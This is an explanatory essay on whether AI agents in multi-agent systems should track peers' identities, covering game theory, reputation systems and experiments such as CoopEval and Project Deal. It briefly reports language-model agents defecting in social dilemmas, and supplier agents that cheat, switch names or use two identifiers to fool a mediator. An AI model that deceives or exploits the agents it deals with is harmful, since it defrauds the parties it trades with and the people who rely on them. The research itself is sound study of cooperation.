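# Should AI agents in multi-agent systems track the identity of individual peers?

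## What does it mean for an agent to track a peer's identity?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs that act in a shared environment, such as those that control warehouse robots or trade on an exchange. Each program acts on its own information and often towards its own goal. Many newer systems consist of language-model agents, which are programs built around a model trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. These agents are given instructions, a goal and tools such as a web browser or a payment account. They deal with peers, which are other agents that have no authority over them. The designer decides how much an agent can find out about the particular peer it meets, from a record of everything that peer has done to no way of telling whether they have met before.

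Trade is a convenient example of the choice, and researchers have already built simulated markets for AI agents. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents for customers and businesses find one another, exchange messages and close deals. In the simulation of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a buyer agent sees only the quality and price that a seller advertises. The seller may be lying, and the buyer learns the true quality after paying.

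A purchasing agent might order machine parts from ten supplier agents. Each supplier can send sound parts or shoddy ones, and the purchaser can pay in full or find a pretext to withhold money. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a social dilemma, in which each side gains by not cooperating although both do better if both cooperate. Each side gets 2 points if both deal fairly and 1 if both cheat, or "defect". If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns one more point whatever the other side does (3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0), so two agents that follow this reasoning get 1 each instead of 2.

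Now suppose the purchaser always pays in full, five of the ten suppliers always send sound parts, and the other five never do. Each order brings the purchaser 2 if the parts are sound and 0 if they aren't, so twenty orders bring at most 40. The purchaser's total depends on what it can know about the suppliers.

With no labels, the purchaser is in a condition of anonymity, meaning it cannot tell which supplier it is dealing with. It sends each order to one of the ten at random, possibly one that cheated it the day before, and the twenty orders bring 20 on average. The purchaser may notice that half of all deliveries are bad and leave the market, but it cannot do better while it stays.

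A type label marks a class of agents that tend to behave alike, such as copies of one model. Suppose five suppliers run on model A, four of them honest, and five run on model B, only one of them honest. A purchaser that has learned the difference orders only from the A group and averages 32. The one dishonest A supplier now gets one order in five, up from one in ten, and the honest B supplier gets none.

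Labels can also last for only one task. The suppliers appear as numbers 1 to 10, and the system reshuffles the numbers when the task ends. If a task takes four orders, the purchaser can drop a supplier after a bad delivery and stay with the first honest one for the rest of the task. It has to search again in each new task, and it meets an average of about 0.83 cheats before it finds an honest supplier. Each cheat reduces its payoff by 2. Its total over five tasks averages about 31.7, slightly less than with the type label.

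A pseudonym is a lasting identifier that does not reveal its owner. With pseudonyms, the purchaser loses about 1.7 points searching once and then keeps its honest supplier permanently, which brings the average to 38.3. If it also knows the types and starts with the A group, the average reaches 39.6.

A verified identity adds proof of who is responsible for the supplier. In this example, it doesn't help the purchaser choose a supplier, because a pseudonym is enough for that. It helps after a bad delivery, when the purchaser wants its money back and needs a company to claim it from. The figures also overstate how well the pseudonym works, since they assume that suppliers never change their conduct or their names. A supplier could defeat the purchaser's simple rule by dealing honestly nine times and cheating on a large tenth order, or by cheating and returning under a new name.

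### Four separate capacities

To track a peer's identity, the purchaser draws on four separate capacities: telling peers apart now, recognising one of them later, remembering what it did, and proving who it is. A system can have each of these without the next.

A system can tell parties apart without recognising them. Andreas Pfitzmann and Marit Hansen's *Anon Terminology v0.33* gives the example of a random number that an online bank generates for a single transaction. The number distinguishes the payment from all others made in the same minute, but nobody can link it to last week's payment. Similarly, a machine in a computer network without names can number its own connections and so distinguish the neighbour on line 1 from the neighbour on line 2, even though neither has a name that a third machine could use.

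An agent can recognize a peer without remembering how that peer behaved. The SSH program, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, keeps a list of the cryptographic keys of machines it has connected to and warns the user if a familiar machine presents a new key. The list doesn't record how those machines behaved. Language-model agents are often in the same position, because the model carries nothing over from one session to the next unless the surrounding software puts it into the text the model reads. Even if that text includes a list of peers' names, the designer has to separately supply a log of what each peer delivered.

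The designer faces a similar choice in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), where several agents in a shared environment learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Each agent observes its surroundings as a list of numbers. If the numbers describing a given peer always appear in the same places in the list, training can produce an agent that treats peer 3 differently from peer 4. If the designer shuffles those places before each round of play, what the agent learns about "peer 3" in one round won't help it in the next.

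An agent can also remember conduct without any proof of identity. The purchaser may keep notes on "Supplier 7" even though any program on the network can send messages under that name. Pfitzmann and Hansen call such a reputation insecure, because someone else may use the name and spoil the record for its holder and for everyone who relies on it. They propose a name that the holder can use to authenticate its messages. In practice this is usually a public key. The holder signs messages with a matching private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes decentralised identifiers that use such a pair of keys and follow a World Wide Web Consortium standard.

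In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that a public key proves only control of a pair of keys, not which person or company is responsible for the agent or which program is running. They propose an identifier computed from the agent's code, its configuration, its user's identity and a random number, so that a later check can expose a change in any of them. In their prototype, an agent took roughly 39 to 48 seconds to produce a proof for a small amount of data, and a verifier took less than a tenth of a second to check it. Because this is too slow for proving every message, they suggest producing proofs in batches or when a dispute arises.

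Proof of identity does not establish a track record either. A supplier that opened this morning can present a valid certificate of ownership, so a buyer will know whom to sue without knowing whether to expect sound parts.

An agent might be able to recognise its peers by their behaviour, without labels, as people recognise a friend's handwriting. *AI Identity* (2026) rules this out because language-model agents are nondeterministic, so the same prompt may lead to materially different actions on different occasions. That reason seems too weak, since people are inconsistent too, and a long enough sample of their habits still identifies them. Copies of one model are a harder obstacle. They share the same habits, so their behaviour might reveal which model an agent is dealing with but not which copy.

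Tracking a peer's identity raises the question of what counts as one agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) assigns identifiers to instances, such as a single chat session with a model. It compares an AI system's identifier to that of a particular Boeing 747, which identifies one aircraft even though much of the information attached to it applies to all 747s. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also treats a unique identifier for an instance as the minimum, to which a developer may add certifications or a description of the system. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines an instance as the running software and model together with its state, memory and history of interactions. Under that definition, an agent that exists for a few seconds gets its own identifier.

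Identifiers this fine suit an investigator who wants to trace a single harmful action, but they may not help the purchaser much. If a supplier's company starts a new instance for every order, an instance identifier is valid for only one task, however strong its cryptography. This case is realistic. *AgentDID* (Xu, 2026) observes that existing identity systems assume persistent identifiers, while the identities of AI agents are short-lived. To carry experience from one order to the next, the purchaser needs a label for something that outlasts the instance, such as the model version or the operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it.

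### Who holds the knowledge

A purchaser that keeps its own notes can practise direct reciprocity, which means treating a peer according to how it treated you. Indirect reciprocity, treating a peer according to how it treated others, needs a label that several agents share. Pfitzmann and Hansen describe an arrangement that allows direct reciprocity but blocks indirect reciprocity, in which an agent uses a different lasting name with each partner. Each purchaser can then recognise its own supplier, but two purchasers who compare notes cannot discover that the same supplier cheated them both.

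A shared registry removes that obstacle by keeping the knowledge in one place, and some designs, such as *TessIndex* (2026), also link an agent's records to an accountable owner. But the purchaser then depends on the registry being up to date. Zhang and colleagues simulated networks in which agents looked for partners through a central directory. Every request succeeded while all members stayed online. The success rate in a 200-member network fell to 87.5% under the heaviest random dropout they tried, because the directory kept listing partners that had dropped out.

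An overseer may also know the peers' identities when the peers themselves do not. A bank knows who holds each account, though someone who pays into the account may not. Pfitzmann and Hansen generalise this to an "identity broker", a trusted party that checks who stands behind a name and discloses it only under agreed conditions, for instance after abuse. The peers can then remain strangers and still hold each other to account. A deposit can partly replace identification. If a supplier has to leave a deposit that covers claims against it, the purchaser can recover its loss without anyone needing to know who the supplier is. Similarly, in one version of the market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, some products carry a warranty, which shows the buyer that the seller has something at risk.

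Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows that an overseer can know things about agents that the parties do not. Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees in four parallel versions of a market, posting under their owners' names. In two of the versions, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The organisers knew which model acted for whom, but the employees did not find out until they had answered a survey about their deals. The parties could therefore see a truthful and lasting label for each agent, its owner's name, but not its type, which here means the model it ran on.

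The type of model affected prices. The same broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Across items that sold more than once, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet the employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is even-handed. This was a small market among colleagues who had volunteered, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings. But an employee who saw only names and prices had little chance of noticing the disadvantage, while the organisers could measure it because they knew which model each agent used.

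### Where the question comes from

Computer scientists and biologists came to the question separately. In computing, the usual starting point is *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* (Angluin, 1980), which examines what processors without names can compute together and shows that in some networks they cannot choose a leader.

In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers asked how natural selection could favour an animal that helps an unrelated one at a cost to itself. He answered that the helper gains in the long run if the other returns the favour, provided that helpers withhold help from those that don't reciprocate. An animal that helps at random benefits cheats as much as anyone else. To withhold help from cheats, it must meet them again and have some way of recognising them.

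In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to argue that retaliation cannot restrain a defector that disappears among strangers after each encounter. Animals that can recognise many individuals avoid this problem. Simpler organisms can avoid it too, if they have so few partners that the next encounter is bound to be with the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Biological Altruism* also notes that reciprocity may evolve without any ability to recognise individuals if each individual deals with only one or a few others in its lifetime.

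## Can self-interested agents cooperate without recognising one another?

Two agents that only ever deal with each other don't need identity labels. The prospect of dealing with each other again can make cooperation worthwhile even if each cares only about its own payoff. This case is a benchmark for groups in which partners change and agents can't recognise one another.

### Two agents that always meet each other

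Suppose the purchaser in the earlier example has only one supplier. After each order there is a probability δ that another will follow, and neither side knows which order will be the last. The payoffs are the same as before. Each side gets 2 if both deal fairly and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both agents follow a rule that game theorists call the grim trigger. Each deals fairly until the other cheats, then cheats on every later order.

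A supplier that considers cheating can compare two totals. If it deals fairly, it gets 2 from the present order and 2 from every later one. The expected number of orders, counting the present one, is 1/(1 − δ), so its expected total is 2/(1 − δ). If it cheats, it gets 3 now and 1 from each later order, which comes to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Fair dealing pays at least as well if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

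which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Cheating gains one point once and then loses one point on every later order. The expected number of later orders is δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 1 when δ is 1/2. When δ is 0.8 it is 4, so the supplier would give up four points to gain one.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector could get 5 instead of 3, fair dealing would be worthwhile only if δ were at least 3/4. It also matters that nobody knows when the dealings will end. If both sides knew that the twentieth order was the last, neither would have anything to lose by cheating on it. Both would foresee this, so they would have no reason to protect the relationship on the nineteenth order either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order.

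A high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If both agents cheat from the start, neither gains by being the first to deal fairly, so mutual cheating is also stable.

### Random partners and contagious punishment

Now suppose many agents trade, the system pairs them at random in each round, and nobody has a label. A cheated agent can't retaliate against the culprit, because it will probably meet someone else next and wouldn't recognise the culprit anyway. If victims keep dealing fairly, a cheat gains an extra point every round without penalty.

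Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each agent knows only its own experience. An agent deals fairly until someone cheats it, and then cheats everyone it meets. Its innocent partners follow the same rule, so they start cheating too. Economists call this contagious punishment, and it eventually hurts the original cheater because nobody deals fairly any more. Each agent has to remember only whether cheating has ever occurred in one of its own deals.

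Cheating can spread quickly under this rule. If one agent in a group of eight cheats in the first round, perhaps by mistake, the rule requires both that agent and its victim to cheat from then on, so two agents cheat in the second round. If every cheater meets a fair partner, four cheat in the third round and all eight in the fourth. The number of cheaters can at most double each round, so even a group of about a thousand could all be cheating after ten rounds. The spread is usually a little slower, because two cheaters sometimes meet and convert nobody. Converting all eight agents takes 4.1 rounds on average instead of three.

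With these payoffs, each cheating agent lowers the group's total by one point, since a pair earns 4 if both deal fairly, 3 if one cheats and 2 if both do. Over twenty rounds, eight agents could earn up to 320 points. After a single lapse in the first round, the group never recovers and earns about 140 points less on average.

If the agents could recognise one another, the victim could retaliate against the culprit alone. The two would meet in one round out of seven, and the group would lose about 6 points from the lapse over the same twenty rounds. But personal retaliation is a weaker threat. In a group of four, it deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.75, whereas contagious punishment deters it from about 0.69, and both thresholds rise as the group grows. Anonymous agents can therefore have good reason to cooperate, but a lapse by one of them harms the whole group.

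Lapses also become more frequent as the group grows. Suppose each agent cheats by accident in 1% of its deals. A pair can expect its first accident after about 50 rounds, a group of eight after about 13, and a group of a hundred within the first two. This matters in practice for language-model agents because they are nondeterministic.

Another difficulty is that victims may not want to punish. A cheated agent that starts cheating others hastens the collapse of a market in which it could still profit. It may prefer to accept the loss and keep dealing fairly, and then the threat of punishment is not credible. Kandori's result therefore requires that agents lose enough by dealing fairly with a cheat. Camera and Gioffré (2013), in *A tractable analysis of contagious equilibria*, derived exact formulas for what an agent can expect to earn once the punishment has begun, which makes this incentive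 easier to check. In a group of four with the payoffs used here, a victim always does better by joining in the cheating.

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) found that cooperation between agents who cannot recognise one another "need not be extraordinarily fragile". A lecture from Northwestern University (2023) divides the argument into three steps. First, Ellison lets all agents see the same random number at the end of each round. If it falls within a certain range, everyone returns to cooperating at once, so a punishment can end without anyone finding out who started it. This makes cooperation possible however large the gain from cheating or the loss from being cheated. Second, he shows that sufficiently patient agents can cooperate without the shared number. Third, he shows that cooperation survives a small rate of mistakes and remains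 nearly efficient.

A designer of software agents could easily broadcast such a number. If it triggered a fresh start in one round out of ten, a lapse would lead to about ten bad rounds instead of spoiling all the remaining ones. But the agents would have to be more patient, because shorter punishments deter less. The "small rate" of accidents also has to be small for the group as a whole. An accident rate of 1% is low for a pair, but in a group of a hundred it would set off a new punishment almost immediately after each fresh start.

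Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, extended the positive result far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. They showed that sufficiently patient anonymous agents need no records or communication to sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure on its own. So, in theory, self-interested agents can cooperate without recognising one another. But the proofs assume that all agents already follow the same rule and expect the others to follow it, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is also stable for everyone to cheat.

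People seem able to cooperate to some extent without recognising one another. In Camera and Casari's (2009) *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*, participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of four with randomly changing partners. They sustained some cooperation even when anonymous, and some forms of monitoring and punishment raised it significantly. Participants mostly punished selectively rather than punishing the whole group. This suggests that people don't favour contagious punishment when they can target the defector, although it works in theory.

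### Hiding identities in a shared task

Many joint tasks involve a whole group rather than separate deals between pairs. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared identifiable and anonymous groups in a simple video game called Clean Up. Five players earn points by picking apples in an orchard. As pollution builds up in a nearby river, the apples grow back more slowly and eventually stop growing. A player can't pick apples while cleaning the river, but everyone benefits from the cleaning, so each player would prefer the others to do it.

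The researchers had 120 people play in groups of five under two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had its own colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all other players appeared in the same lavender, and players saw only their own bar. Each group played seven rounds of about two minutes in each condition, and half the groups started with the anonymous one.

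The researchers also used multi-agent reinforcement learning to train two populations of 120 agents, one for each condition. Every agent had its own neural network, and each training round used five agents drawn at random. An agent could therefore follow a peer's behaviour within a round but had little chance to build a lasting relationship with it.

Agents that pursue only apples generally fail to learn to clean, so the researchers added a second reward for reputation. An agent's total reward is r = rₑ + rᵢ, where rₑ comes from the game, mostly from apples, and

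rᵢ = −α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0).

In this formula, c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group average. The researchers drew α at random between 2.4 and 3.0 for each agent, and β between 0.16 and 0.20. An agent two units below the average loses about 5.4 points, while one two units above it loses about 0.36, so the penalty for falling behind is roughly fifteen times the penalty for doing too much. The measure of recent cleaning, which serves as the agent's reputation, goes up by one with each cleaning step and otherwise shrinks by 3% per step. Past cleaning therefore loses half its weight after about 23 steps of a 1,000-step round.

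| Average per group and round | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Points earned | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

People and agents played with different settings, so the useful comparison is between identifiable and anonymous groups within each. Among both people and agents, identifiable groups cleaned more and earned more. They also took turns more, as measured by a score that is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate. Groups that rotated more tended to earn more. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for a little under half of the agents' gain from being identifiable and a little under a third of the people's. Groups could instead have divided the river into territories, but identifiable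 groups did this less than anonymous ones.

In this game, anonymous groups of people still did 85% as much cleaning and earned 80% as many points as groups whose members could be identified, so Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that anonymity "destroys" cooperation is too strong for people. Anonymity reduced the trained agents' earnings much more, to 56% of what they earned when identifiable.

It is also unclear how much of the loss came from hiding identities. The anonymous condition hid the other players' contributions as well as their colours. For the agents, the researchers added heavy noise to the data on who had cleaned how much. The formula for the reward rᵢ uses only the agent's own cleaning and the group average, so an agent could calculate it exactly without telling any two peers apart, but noise in the contribution data distorts it directly. Identities may still have helped the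 agents to take turns, but comparing the two populations can't establish how much. A better test would vary identity and contribution information separately, for instance by giving players distinct colours without bars, or by showing accurate bars in an order that keeps changing.

The people's answers to a questionnaire suggest that being watched mattered to them. On a seven-point scale, their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. When the display had five bars, 94% said they had paid attention to it, compared with 33% when it had only their own bar. In both conditions, players could fine each other, which cost the player who issued the fine 2 pence and the player who received it 20 pence. Anonymity didn't rule out all targeted punishment, because a player could fine someone standing idle in front of them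 without knowing who it was.

In earlier studies, some by members of Hughes's team, researchers trained agents to clean the river by making them dislike unequal rewards, having them imitate the "niceness" of others' behaviour, or rewarding them for influencing others. None of these methods depends on knowing which peer did what, so Hughes and colleagues believe that anonymity wouldn't affect these agents, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a designer who controls the training of every agent can get cooperation without recognition by choosing suitable rewards. That doesn't help in an open market, where other companies' agents have their own goals.

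### Language-model agents with fixed and changing partners

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case. They instructed language models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas and changed only the rules under which the models met. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

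One dilemma was the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used above. In a public goods game, three agents each decide whether to put one point into a pool, which grows by half and is split equally, so a contributor gets back only half of the point it puts in. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a price from 2 to 5. Both do well if both name 5, but each gains by naming a price slightly below the other's. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest money with another, which decides whether to share the returns.

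With no further rules, the newer models almost always defected, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then tried several arrangements that can make cooperation rational. In repeated play, an agent keeps the same partner or partners and sees what they did in the last three rounds. In two other versions, partners change at random every round, and the agent sees a record of its new partner's recent games. The longer version of this record also covers the games of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn. The last two arrangements add a third-party mediator or a contract with binding payments.

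The table shows the average payoffs from the different games on a common scale, where 0 is the payoff if all agents defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added rules | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repeated play, same partners | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
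| Changing partners, long record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In repeated play, the researchers told the agents that another round would follow with probability 0.8, well above the threshold of 1/2. A memory of three rounds is also long enough, because an agent that cheats in the prisoner's dilemma gains one point but loses an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95, over three rounds of retaliation. The models' 0.77 in this game shows that they largely acted on these incentives. Varying the continuation probability between 0.7 and 0.9, or the memory between two and four rounds, made little difference.

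Repeated play did much worse in the public goods game, even though each agent could see which of its two partners had failed to contribute. One likely reason is that an agent could not punish that partner alone. Its only punishment was to stop contributing, which also hurt the other partner and gave it a reason to stop as well.

The drop from 0.59 to 0.32 doesn't isolate the effect of anonymity, because the agents with changing partners weren't anonymous. The prompts gave each of them a number, such as "Agent #10", and listed what that agent had done. Takahashi (2010), in *Community Enforcement When Players Observe Partners' Past Play*, had already shown that such information can be enough to sustain cooperation in theory, even in a very large population. CoopEval didn't test changing partners without these records.

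The two conditions also grouped the models differently. The score for repeated play is an average over separate experiments, one for each combination of models. A model that defects lowers the scores of only the combinations it belongs to, while two cooperative models do well together. With changing partners, the researchers apparently put the models into a common pool, and each agent drew new partners from it every round. A few defectors could then harm everyone, and their victims' retaliation would appear in the records that later partners saw. The difference of 0.27 therefore reflects both the mixing of the models and the loss of a steady partner.

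The models did worse with the longer record, although it should have helped by letting an agent check whether its partner had a good reason to defect in the past (the next section explains why this matters). Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the extra information may have become clutter. With both kinds of record, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other agents' intentions in their written reasoning far more often than under the other rules. They also had no way to agree on what counts as good conduct. Tewolde cautions that the study compares particular versions of these arrangements, and that designing the records differently might change the ranking.

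The researchers also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that get higher payoffs. Without added rules, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative GPT-4o disappeared. Under repeated play it rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediators and contracts it rose to almost 1. Competition can therefore favour cooperative agents if the rules reward cooperation. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for changing partners, where an agent's score depends on the whole pool.

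### Mediators and contracts

Mediators and contracts worked best in CoopEval, and neither requires an agent to remember anything about its peers. They change the incentives within a single deal, so they can work even if the two sides never meet again.

A mediator is a program that acts for any agent that delegates its decision to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan can be to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for the delegating agent if only one does. If the purchaser delegates, the supplier gets 2 by delegating too, but at most 1 by acting for itself, because the mediator then defects for the purchaser. If the purchaser doesn't delegate, the supplier still loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator defects for it, and defecting is its best reply anyway. An agent can therefore delegate safely without knowing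 anything about the other agent.

Contracts attach payments to actions. Suppose both sides sign an agreement under which anyone who cheats pays the other 2 points. A supplier that cheats a fair purchaser then gets 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 it would get by dealing fairly. If the purchaser cheats, the supplier gets 0 + 2 = 2 by dealing fairly and 1 by cheating too, since the two payments cancel out. Dealing fairly is now better whatever the other side does, so the game is no longer a dilemma. The contract takes effect only if everyone signs it, but a rational agent will sign, because each side gets 2 with it and 1 without it.

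The models in CoopEval had to design these arrangements themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, the agents voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it rational for everyone to delegate, though the rate was lower in the other two games. Mediators did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator.

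However, agents can split the gains unequally even when the average score is high. Under contracts, the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Contracts move points between agents, so an agent that negotiates or signs carelessly can lose points to another. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged slightly less than it would have got if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely.

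Both arrangements still require some identification. In the experiment, the software that ran the game tracked who had done what and moved the points automatically. In a real market, if the supplier sends shoddy parts, whoever enforces the contract has to establish that the parts are bad, link the delivery to the supplier that signed, and be able to collect the payment. A label that lasts for one deal is enough if the supplier has left a large enough deposit. The enforcer needs the operator's name only if the deposit falls short and it has to pursue the operator for the rest.

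A mediator needs even less information about the agents, since its plan depends only on how many have delegated. But it must actually control their decisions. Otherwise, a supplier could delegate, secretly send shoddy parts, and still benefit from the purchaser's cooperation. The mediator must also be sure that it is counting separate agents, because one party with two identifiers could delegate under both and make it look as if two agents had agreed to cooperate.

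## Can a shared reputation replace personal memory of each peer?

The purchaser in the first example lost about 1.7 points while it searched for an honest supplier. If ten purchasers each rely on their own memory, each repeats that search, and they lose about 17 points in total. If they share what they learn, the other nine can avoid the losses the first one took. Sharing also helps an agent that meets each partner only once, since its own memory of past partners is useless.

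In indirect reciprocity, someone observes how an agent treats its partner. The observer, which may be the partner itself, judges the act by some rule and records the verdict under the agent's identifier. Later, a stranger looks up that identifier before deciding how to treat the agent. The identifier has to last from one interaction to the next, but the agents don't need to remember one another.

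### How often partners must know the record

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when this is worthwhile for a self-interested agent. In their model, helping another agent lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the other's by b. The trading example fits with c = 1 and b = 2, because dealing fairly takes one point from an agent and gives its partner two, whatever the partner does. In the simplest version, an agent has a good record if it helped the last time it had the chance, and a bad record if it refused. A potential helper knows its partner's record with probability q. It refuses if it knows the record is bad, and helps otherwise.

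Suppose everyone follows this rule, and one agent considers never helping. Over a long series of deals, it gets about as many chances to give help as to receive it. For each pair of such chances, an agent that helps earns b − c. An agent that never helps pays nothing, but its partners know its bad record and refuse with probability q, so it earns (1 − q)b. Helping pays better if

b − c > (1 − q)b,

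which simplifies to q > c/b.

With the trading payoffs, helping earns more than never helping only if partners know an agent's record more than half the time. If q, the share of the time they know it, is 0.75, an agent that helps earns 1 point per pair of chances and one that never helps earns 0.5. If q is 0.4, the agent that helps still earns 1, but the one that never helps earns 1.2. When help gives the recipient ten times as many points as the helper loses, any q above 0.1 is enough.

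The series of deals also has to be long enough, because a newcomer starts with a good record and can profit from others' help until its first refusal. Nowak and Sigmund found that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c) when an agent has an even chance of being the helper in each round. With the trading payoffs, the average must exceed 3 rounds if everyone knows the record, 5 if q is 0.75 and 11 if q is 0.6.

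Cooperation also depends on how likely another round is. Suppose an agent can give help in one round and receive it in the next, and the next round happens with probability δ. Refusing to help saves c now but loses an expected δqb in the next round, so helping is the better choice if δq > c/b. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives the condition δ > c/b for learning agents that almost always know each other's records.

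In large groups, q tends to fall. Nowak and Sigmund simulated groups in which about ten random onlookers saw each act. Averaged over many generations, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a group of 20, 47% of a group of 50 and 18% of a group of 100, because ten onlookers are a smaller share of a larger group. A public registry could keep q high in a group of any size if agents report to it and consult it.

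Their simulations also cycled endlessly. Once agents that checked records had driven out the defectors, agents that helped everyone did just as well as those that checked, and they became more common by chance until defectors could return and exploit them. Helping everyone regardless of their records therefore weakens the record-checking that keeps defectors out.

### Which refusals should count against an agent

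Under Nowak and Sigmund's judging rule, image scoring, an agent's record depends only on whether it helped. Suppose agent D has cheated and agent A refuses to help it. The system depends on such refusals, yet A now has a bad record too. The next agent may refuse A and get a bad record in turn, so bad records can spread much like contagious punishment. This gives A a reason to help D. If q is 0.75, refusing D saves A 1 point but loses it an expected 1.5 points the next time it needs help. The condition that makes helping worthwhile therefore applies to helping defectors as well.

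Other rules also consider who received or was denied the help. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares four rules. Under all four, helping an agent with a good record earns a good record and refusing it earns a bad one. They differ in how they judge behaviour towards an agent with a bad record:

| Rule | Helping a bad agent earns | Refusing a bad agent earns |
|---|---|---|
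| Image scoring | a good record | a bad record |
| Simple standing | a good record | a good record |
| Stern judging | a bad record | a good record |
| Shunning | a bad record | a bad record |

Under simple standing and stern judging, A can keep its good record and save a point by refusing to help D. Stern judging also penalises agents that help D, which gives every agent a reason to refuse D and discourages indiscriminate helpers. Shunning has the opposite fault to simple standing, because it gives a bad record to any agent that happens to meet D, whatever that agent does.

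*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) classifies rules by the information they use. A first-order rule, such as image scoring, uses only the act. A second-order rule also uses the recipient's record, and a third-order rule adds the previous record of the agent being judged. A third-order rule gives a verdict of good or bad in each of eight situations, because the agent and the recipient may each be good or bad and the agent may help or refuse. This makes 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

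Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight reputation rules that can maintain cooperation, called the "leading eight". Under all of them, an agent earns a good reputation by helping a good agent and a bad one by refusing to, and a good agent keeps its reputation if it refuses to help a bad one. These principles determine the judgement in five of the eight possible situations. Either judgement works in each of the other three, so there are 2³ = 8 rules. They include simple standing and stern judging.

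However, as *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out, Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that a central authority assigns everyone a public reputation. If agents keep their own lists, a small disagreement can grow. Suppose B saw D cheat but C didn't. When A refuses to help D, B approves, but C thinks A has refused a good agent and marks A as bad. If B then helps A, stern judging leads C to mark B as bad too, so C now mistrusts two agents that followed the rule because it missed one act.

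According to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, such disagreements can split a population into subgroups with little or no cooperation between them. It proposes replacing "good" and "bad" with finer-grained scores, so that one mistaken observation changes an opinion slightly instead of reversing it. Under image scoring, B and C would have agreed about A, though both would have judged it unfairly. Fairer rules depend more on a common view of who has behaved badly, which favors keeping the record in one place.

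### Turning reports into a score

A market usually needs a score based on many deals. The beta formula is a simple way to compute one:

score = (good acts + 1) / (all acts + 2).

This is the best estimate of how likely an agent is to behave well if every likelihood from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the first observation. A newcomer scores 1/2. A supplier whose only delivery was good scores 2/3, or 0.67, and one with nine good deliveries out of ten scores 10/12, or 0.83. The second supplier ranks higher despite its failure because there is more evidence about it.

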